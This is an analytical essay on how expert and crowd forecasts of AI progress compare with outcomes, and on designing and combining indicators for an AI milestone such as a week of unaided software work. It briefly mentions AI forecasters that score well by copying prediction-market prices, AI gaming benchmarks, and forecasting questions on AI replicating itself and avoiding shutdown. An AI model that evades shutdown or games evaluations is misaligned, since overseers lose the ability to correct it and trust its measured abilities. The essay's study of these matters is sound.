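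Expert surveys are difficult to score because most of the dates they forecast are decades away. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) tested two surveys early, the 2016 ESPAI and their own from 2019. For each survey, they added up, across milestones, the probabilities respondents gave for arrival by 1 January 2022. The sum is the number of milestones respondents should have expected AI to reach by then. Zhang and colleagues then counted how many it had actually reached.

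The researchers' 2016 answers implied that 3.92 milestones would be reached, and two were; their 2019 answers implied 1.65, and one was. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test was easy to pass. The 95% interval for the 2016 forecast ran from 1 to 7, so the researchers could have been wrong by a factor of three and still passed.

As a group, the researchers expected slightly too many milestones, but the count also doesn't show their large errors about which ones would arrive and when. AI first beat top professionals at a multiplayer form of poker in July 2019, two years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date. It beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, although their 50% date was late 2033. Even the 2019 respondents, who answered five or six months before that result, put the date at 2024. The milestone that both groups expected soonest, winning the Angry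 Birds competition, hadn't arrived.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. In 2016 the question was when a milestone would be *feasible*, and in 2019 it was when someone would have achieved it and made it public. Outsiders can count only public achievements, so more milestones than the two counted may have become feasible.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP began in 2025, and most of its target dates are still ahead. On several questions AI has already passed the median forecast anyway.

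In the first survey, Tetlock and Karger found that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, was more optimistic than most. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was still more than three years too late.

These numbers apply to different versions of the test. The 94% presumably comes from the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, while LEAP's question uses the original problems, including their errors. Even 75% might be unreachable on the original version. Experts clearly underestimated how good AI would get at this kind of mathematics, but the official resolution could make their forecast look too high.

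Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey that included forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming. The median expert forecast a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

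Neither source explains the discrepancy. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight out of 15, only three more, and a different model, a different quarter's problems or extra attempts could account for the difference. Both scores are far above 14%, or about two problems. But on a test this small, a score of 33% has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and small changes look large. According to the commenter, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the best score by a single model from one to five, while the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose only from three to five.

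Time-horizon forecasts depend heavily on which trend people have in mind. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

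On METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, the 80% horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to 3.7 by the end of December. On its trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, it would have reached 5.8 hours. Both figures assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. The experts' forecasts were therefore close to the slower trend. Todd forecast six hours, close to the faster trend, and considers that forecast on track. He attributes many of his earlier misses to forecasting between the two trends, which he did because nobody could tell early in 2025 whether the faster one would last.

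### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest miss, measured in years, is in ESPAI's 2024 round. Todd reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Researchers' median forecast of 2054 still left some chance of a solution in 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would have meant about a 4% chance of a solution in the first 21 months. One event that unlikely is weak evidence against a forecaster. But by October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems besides Navier–Stokes, which would have been very surprising to a forecaster who expected to wait until the 2050s.

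In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who expected it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". This one correct prediction doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster in general, since somebody was bound to make it.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts were too high. An early Metaculus median for the best FrontierMath score of 2025 was 65.7%, with a middle range of 52% to 78.5%. The actual best score was 40.7%, below that range. However, only 15 people had made a forecast at that point. When 22 had, the median was 42.4%, close to the actual score, but some of the year's results were probably known by then.

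AI Digest's survey on the same question is a much better test because 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for five benchmarks with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
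| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so its last column may be out of date.)

These forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change, even from o3's scores, would have been off by 30. The uncertainty was also about right, with 81% of the 80% intervals containing the result on average. The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and followers on social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. They were probably as optimistic about AI as any large group of forecasters,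 and their optimism about benchmarks was roughly correct.

The near-perfect 40% forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. Epoch AI's author also admits overreacting to o3, expecting more than 50% and considering 75% reasonable.

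*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened in 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%.

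The single figure combines very uneven results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether they are compared with the trajectory the model implied or the one on the published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February.

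The two graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, although they published the spreadsheet. If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027, which is a milder failure than 65% sounds. Most other forecasts in this section missed by more.

### Forecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to expect what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

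Like forecasts of benchmark scores, forecasts of AI revenue and workplace use have been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. For three of Todd's own formal forecasts, the outcomes fell within his intervals, while two forecasts were much too low.

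His ranking of experts above superforecasters agrees with XPT's AI results. The verdict on company leaders is less secure. Superforecasters gave numbers for dated questions, while executives mostly make remarks in interviews and essays, without probabilities or resolution criteria. Anyone comparing the two has to decide which remarks count and what would have made them true. An executive's prediction that AI will be "like a country of experts" in two years is hard to score. Leaders also know about unreleased models, and they can spend money to make some of their predictions come true, as OpenAI did with the Millennium problems.

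### A good forecast of a disputed indicator

Almost all of these studies test whether forecasters correctly predicted an indicator, such as a score, a date or an announcement, but not whether the indicator meant what people took it to mean. These two questions have clearly different answers in a recent case from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems compete with superforecasters to forecast real events.

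*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI system, with AI scores improving by 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, they projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

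LEAP respondents predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on the benchmark later than the straight-line extrapolation did. Their median dates were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The extrapolation was much closer than the respondents' forecasts, even considering that matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

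It is less clear whether AI now forecasts as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. AI systems have since answered different questions, so their scores can be compared with the human ones only through a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The test of parity is also lenient, because with wide error bars a system can be noticeably worse than superforecasters and still be statistically indistinguishable from them.

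A more serious problem is that AI systems can copy market forecasts. On part of the benchmark, they see the current price on a prediction market, and a system that repeats a good market's price gets a good score without much ability to forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the leading systems of 2026 also copy the prices.

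Superforecasters had anticipated some of this. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of the reasons they gave LEAP for their relatively early date of 2028. They said that many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where AI has an advantage, and that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one of them should eventually pass the mark by chance. These superforecasters expected AI to reach the indicator early partly because they thought it was a poor one, so their date was not a forecast of when AI would match human judgment.

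### Scores that say little about the milestone

A forecaster can score well on LEAP's Millennium question for 2027 despite being wrong about the milestone. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and now calls that "woefully off". If he was answering LEAP's question, he will almost certainly get an excellent score.

RE-Bench raises the same issue, though its resolution criteria caused no trouble. AI Digest's respondents predicted the score almost exactly, and at 1.13 it was above the level set by human experts. But Epoch AI warns that the tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster could predict every RE-Bench score for years and learn little about when AI will automate research. The leading models still fell short when Epoch AI later tested them on its own staff's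 work.

METR (2025) reports one of the few studies that asked people in advance how informative an indicator would be. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster. Their medians converged somewhat, to 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups agreed that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks wouldn't be significantly informative, since many of them already expected AI to have mastered the benchmark by 2027. Such answers show only what people believe about an indicator, but they are easy to collect before anyone builds a forecasting question on it.

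AI Digest's survey offers a rougher check, because it included effects outside the laboratory. The respondents who forecast benchmark scores so well expected the leading companies' combined revenue to reach $16 billion a year. It reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained that result. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They could evidently predict benchmark scores without being able to predict how much people would pay for AI or worry about it.

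The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Those probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category. OpenAI's own rules determined each outcome, so the score reflects both respondents' knowledge of the models and their guesses about OpenAI.

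No one has yet shown that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, the property Dafoe called "fractal". In XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on risks by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy can't settle which group is right about the 2030s. Epoch AI notes that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

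### Fewer independent tests than it seems

Most of the outcomes in these studies came from the same burst of progress in language models, so the misses are not separate pieces of evidence. If XPT's four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have given all four together a chance of 1 in 32,000 and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, if whatever produced an olympiad gold was bound to produce the three benchmark scores as well, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. That would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower figure than a table with four rows suggests.

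AI Digest's five benchmarks overlap in the same way. Epoch AI observes that models that do well on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to do well on the other three. Having 421 respondents doesn't make up for this overlap, because they all forecast the same year.

Scoring forecasts early makes them look too slow. A forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 can prove too slow at any time before then, but it can't prove too fast until 2030. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving within five years, with the same chance every year, two or three should have arrived after two years. Those will all look like underestimates, and no overestimates can have shown up yet. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, the 2054 date and part of Todd's comparison were scored early in this way. The results may still be right, and it would be hard to attribute 94%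 four years early to this bias. But the fairest tests, such as AI Digest's survey and the count by Zhang and colleagues, have a fixed closing date for every question, and their results are much more mixed.

The choice of questions can also bias the results. People write questions about benchmarks that are in the news and have plenty of room for scores to rise, and developers work hardest on those same benchmarks. Questions about neglected tests like Angry Birds would more often make forecasters look too optimistic. People who publish comparisons of forecasts with outcomes also usually do so because something surprising has happened.

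Finally, the record covers a short and unusual period. Apart from the early surveys, nearly all of these forecasts date from 2022 or later, and Todd notes that progress sped up after 2024. When progress is fast, someone who always expects it to be fast will outrank someone who weighs the evidence carefully. Nobody knows how company leaders, experts and superforecasters would compare during a slowdown, because there hasn't been one. The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will extend the record to forecasts made eight years ahead.

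## Choosing and combining indicators for one milestone

Suppose the milestone is an AI system that can do a week of a software engineer's work unaided. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* projected that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend of the previous six years continued for two to four more. By one measure, agents reached week-long tasks in only 20 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

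In the same tests, however, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A benchmark question might therefore resolve as yes in the same month that a panel of engineers would judge this milestone unmet.

### What counts as a week of work

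METR's task times come mostly from skilled contractors who had never seen the project before. Someone who already knows the code would probably be faster, so METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire. For this milestone, a week of work should mean what an engineer who knows the code can do in 40 hours without AI. Excluding AI matters for long-range questions because an engineer with the AI tools of 2032 may do far more in a week.

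The work also has to be a single task rather than a set of separate ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

Reliability also matters. Faisal's figure presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, but that rate varies between tasks. On tasks of about its own time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks will fail needs a higher rate, and 80% seems a reasonable minimum. By the earlier formula, with β = 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. Raising the 80% horizon to 40 hours would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace.

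### Three questions about it

> **Benchmark.** Will METR publish, by 31 March 2028, an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for an AI system released by 31 December 2027? The estimate must use METR's November 2026 task suite, and the lower end of its 95% interval must be at least 20 hours.

> **Panel.** Will a panel accept the work of a single AI system, released by 31 December 2027, on at least 16 of 20 tasks? Four companies supply the tasks from their own backlogs, and an engineer who knows the code must expect each to take 35 to 45 hours without AI. Seven engineers with no ties to an AI developer vote on each piece of work, and the panel accepts it if a majority would be willing to use it after no more than an hour of corrections.

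> **Publication.** Will a peer-reviewed paper or independently checked report show by 31 December 2027 that an AI system completed at least 80% of a set of 20 or more tasks unaided? Each task must have taken a professional at least 35 hours, and the researchers must have published the list of tasks before the system tried them.

The benchmark question has a rule about the interval because long horizons are hard to measure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A threshold of 40 hours would have fallen inside that interval. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it was then using. The November suite has longer tasks, but they need checking too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation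 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show such irregularities, especially when a suite adds longer tasks.

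The panel has only 20 tasks, but that is enough to separate good systems from mediocre ones. If the judges make no mistakes, a system that can do 90% of such tasks has a 96% chance of passing, one that can do exactly 80% has a 63% chance, and one that can do 60% has a 5% chance. The organiser could also include a few pieces of work by human engineers without telling the judges. If the judges rejected half of those as well, the standard would be too high.

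The advance list matters most for the publication question, because without it a company could try 500 tasks and write up only the 20 that went well.

| | Benchmark | Panel | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the question-writer | Almost nothing if METR runs the test | About $42,000 in judges' time | Almost nothing |
| Delay after a system's release | Weeks, if METR tests it | Two or three months | Six months to two years |
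| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Openness to gaming | Developers can train on similar tasks | Low while the tasks stay private | Researchers may not publish failures |
| Chance of surviving to the deadline | 50% | 85% | 95% |

Apart from METR's delay, these are rough guesses. The panel's cost is based on seven judges spending two hours on each piece at $150 an hour. The benchmark gets a low specificity because its tasks are self-contained and a computer grades them. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. METR also reviews runs for cheating, which limits one kind of gaming but doesn't make the tasks more like a job.

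The benchmark's history is the basis for estimating its chance of survival. METR introduced the first version in March 2025, replaced it in January 2026 and extended it again in November, so each version lasted about ten months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the January version "nearly saturated". The benchmark question has to last 13 months, or 16 including time for publication.

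### Matching the question to its use

For a near deadline, the benchmark is the best of the three indicators. A measurement takes METR at least one or two weeks, and the suite will probably still be in use. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster says that early in 2026 they expected the longest 50% horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The November results showed within months that this was too low. The main risk is that METR may not test the right model. In the summer, METR's list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

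Errors in the measured hours also matter more when the deadline is near. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although doubling times changed by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of reaching 40 hours by a little over four months. If the deadline falls within four months of the expected date, whether the milestone is reached in time may depend more on how METR timed its contractors than on AI progress.

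For a deadline ten years away, an error of four months hardly matters. METR estimated in 2025 that even a tenfold error would shift the date by only about two years. At the current pace, the shift would be one year. But a benchmark is unlikely to last ten years, so the panel is better for a distant deadline. New judges can apply the same definition of a week's work to new tasks, if somebody has set aside money to pay them. The publication question also becomes more useful, because a two-year delay matters less.

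In a scored tournament, the benchmark and the panel should be separate questions, so that forecasters can disagree about METR's measurements without also having to guess how strict the panel's seven engineers will be. The publication question is the least suitable because forecasters would spend much of their effort predicting how long referees take.

Choosing indicators for a policy trigger is harder because the right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. A government that plans to require extra security once AI reaches the milestone may want to combine the benchmark and the panel.

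### "Either" and "both"

Suppose the trigger fires if *either* indicator says yes. It then misses the milestone only if both indicators miss it, and it stays silent without the milestone only if both stay silent. If their errors are independent:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.975

specificity = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

If *both* indicators must say yes, the calculation is reversed:

sensitivity = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

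specificity = 1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.96

The "either" rule therefore detects almost every real arrival but gives a false alarm in 46% of the futures without one, while the "both" rule gives very few false alarms but misses about a third of real arrivals.

It is optimistic to assume that the panel's errors are independent of the benchmark's. If the engineers have read about METR's result, or if the companies pick tidy tasks that resemble METR's, the panel and the benchmark will tend to be wrong together. The next table holds each indicator's error rates fixed and varies only how often the errors coincide.

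| How often errors coincide | "Either": sensitivity | "Either": specificity | "Both": sensitivity | "Both": specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.975 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.96 |
| Halfway between chance and the maximum | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| As often as possible | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the last row, "either" gives the same results as the benchmark alone and "both" gives the same results as the panel alone, so the organiser gains nothing by combining the two indicators. People who wrongly assume the indicators are independent will also be overconfident. Starting from a 30% belief in the milestone, they would go to 88% after two yeses, when the correct figure is 76% because the second yes adds no information.

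The best remedy is to choose indicators that are likely to fail for different reasons. Here that means using messy tasks from private projects and judges who don't know the benchmark score. Testing several older models on both indicators would give a rough idea of how often both are wrong at the same time.

With independent errors and the same 30% belief, the cheapest rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

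| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.9 times | Both |
| 1.9 to 3.7 times | Panel alone |
| More than 3.7 times | Either |

The benchmark alone is never the best choice, and if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to act without waiting for either indicator. These figures leave out the cost of the panel, which the organiser can reduce by running the benchmark first. Under "both", the panel needs to meet only if the benchmark result is positive, which happens in 55% of futures, and under "either", only if it is negative, which happens in the other 45%.

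Anyone who wants to know about AI, and doesn't need a single trigger, should keep the two answers separate.

| Benchmark | Panel | Belief in the milestone, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88% |
| No | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | No | 21% |
| No | No | 2% |

"Either" groups the first three rows together, although they range from 21% to 88%. A reader who learns only the result of "either" has an expected Brier score of 0.16 for the milestone, compared with 0.12 for the panel alone, 0.11 for "both", and 0.10 for the two separate answers. "Either" is therefore a poor way to inform people, even when it is a sensible alarm.

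Adding the publication question and requiring any two of the three gives a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.90, slightly better than the panel alone. But a paper would probably test AI on tasks like METR's, so its errors would not be independent and the real gain would be smaller.

### A 2019 question with three ways to say yes

The 2019 question database mentioned in the first section includes an early attempt at an "either" rule. The question was whether a neural model would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve as yes in any of three cases:

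1. A credible report showed such a score on the set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
2. A council of experts judged it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
3. A neural model achieved a result on another benchmark that the council judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

The last two conditions cover the Othello problem and a change of fashion in benchmarks. The database's creators rated the question's robustness as "high".

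But three ways to reach a yes also mean three chances of a false yes. If each had a 10% chance of producing a false yes and their errors were independent, the overall chance would be 27%. The council would decide two of the three, so its errors on those two might well coincide. If they always did, the overall chance would be 19%. The 95% bar makes a false yes from the council less likely, but it doesn't apply to the first condition.

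A yes would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean that AI had passed the exam, could have passed if someone had tried, or had done something else about as hard. Publishing which condition was met would solve this. Without a working council, only the question's first condition would have remained.

A *fallback* is often better than a list of alternatives because it applies only when the first indicator can't be used to resolve the question. In the software example, the panel could decide only if METR's suite is no longer in use. If that has a 50% chance of happening whether or not AI reaches the milestone, the combined question has a sensitivity of about 0.83 and a specificity of 0.75. It misses the milestone more often than "either" does but gives far fewer false alarms, since the panel can't overrule a negative benchmark result.

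### Is the question worth asking?

Even a well-written question may teach people little about what they want to know. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median forecast of 0.1%, while the eleven experts worried about AI gave a median of 25%. Over eight weeks of reading and debate, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

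Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question's *value of information*. Let U be the event that matters in the end and C a yes on the candidate question. Then

value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D measures how far a belief moves from b to a, so the value is how far a person should expect their belief to move when they learn the answer. In their example, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. A yes would raise the 20% to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The question has 2.1% of the maximum value, which is what the person would gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. That was about as good as the best questions for the worried group. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question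 for each person, the median was 5.3% of the maximum for the worried group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

They also measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair for this question started at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely move. If it were no, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The pair's combined forecast gave a yes a 22% chance.

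Weighting the two gaps by those chances gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, presumably because their measure uses a logarithmic scale. By either figure, one of the best questions they found would close about a twentieth of the disagreement on average, and only because it would probably resolve as no.

The question closest to the software milestone was whether AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The sceptics gave this a 70% chance and the worried group 65%. The question's value was 0.5% of the maximum for the median worried participant and zero for the median sceptic. Another question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried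 group 10%. The Navier–Stokes proof probably meets that condition, but by their own forecasts, neither group's median view of the risk should have changed much.

Such questions may still be worth asking for other purposes. If U is the software milestone, with a 30% prior and the error rates assumed above, the benchmark is worth 20% of the maximum, the panel 34%, and the two answers together 46%. The same benchmark can therefore be a good guide to what AI can do but nearly useless for settling an argument about catastrophe. Question-writers can cheaply check whether a question would inform its intended readers by asking a few of them for three numbers: their current belief in U, how likely they think a yes on C is, and what they would believe after a yes. Their belief after a no follows from these. If a yes wouldn't change their belief, a no wouldn't either, and the question isn't worth $42,000.

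The project's rankings are uncertain. Each group had only 11 people, and most forecasts took about ten minutes. One participant said of a question that the numbers were "so extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging" as to be almost meaningless. The values of several questions also can't be added up. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that it didn't ask how the events were correlated, so nobody knows how much people would change their forecasts if several happened at once.

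Choosing indicators also involves a trade-off between how informative they are and how soon they resolve. The worried group's most valuable question, worth 8.9% of the maximum, was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year, but its deadline was 2070.

### Keeping the question alive

A question that runs for more than a year needs maintenance, and missing data is a common problem. In the sample of 100 questions that an expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, three should have been annulled, all because a source was unavailable. A US government shutdown had interrupted one data series, and for the other two questions the named sources didn't publish the figures needed. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

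Naming a second source in advance would save some of these questions. A question about one year's contest is especially at risk, because there may be no other source to use. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema* (Anthony, 2018), a Metaculus question about a language-understanding challenge, attracted 77 forecasters and resolved as ambiguous. The crux about AI replication is better worded, since it accepts "a project with similar objectives" and leaves conflicting findings to a panel. It needed no amendment when ARC Evals changed its name.

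Amendments should carry a date and leave the old wording visible. Rosenberg and colleagues did this for a question about disasters caused by AI. On 10 May 2023 they clarified that AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't count, and on 16 May that a fall in a company's market value wasn't economic damage. Anyone who forecast earlier might have been answering a different question. The fair solution is to notify forecasters, let them update, and score earlier forecasts only if the change couldn't have affected them. METR keeps a similar log for its horizons, which includes the March correction to its curve-fitting. When METR changed its tasks in January, it said that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Questions that use its horizons should be amended after a change like that.

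The wording should not change after the result is known, except to correct a plain error. If it turns out not to cover what happened, annulling the question is better than adding a new rule that favours one side.

Annulment can also distort forecasts. Suppose a benchmark question has a 40% chance of annulment if AI reaches the milestone, because its developers retire the test once models are too good, and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 30% chance should then enter only 22%, even if the benchmark is otherwise a perfect indicator, because annulment removes a larger share of the yes outcomes than of the no outcomes. To prevent this, the software question should say that if METR stops using the suite because models have outgrown it, the panel decides the answer. The question should be annulled only if the panel can't meet within six months.

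Finally, the organiser should record the date, system, result and failed condition of each near miss. For the software question, the first entry would be GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, which reached about a week but presumably at 50% reliability instead of 80%. If later systems pass the panel's test and fail only because METR's interval is too wide, the interval rule is probably too strict, and the next question should relax it. If later systems keep passing the benchmark while the engineers reject 15 of 20 pieces, the benchmark's specificity is even lower than 0.6.
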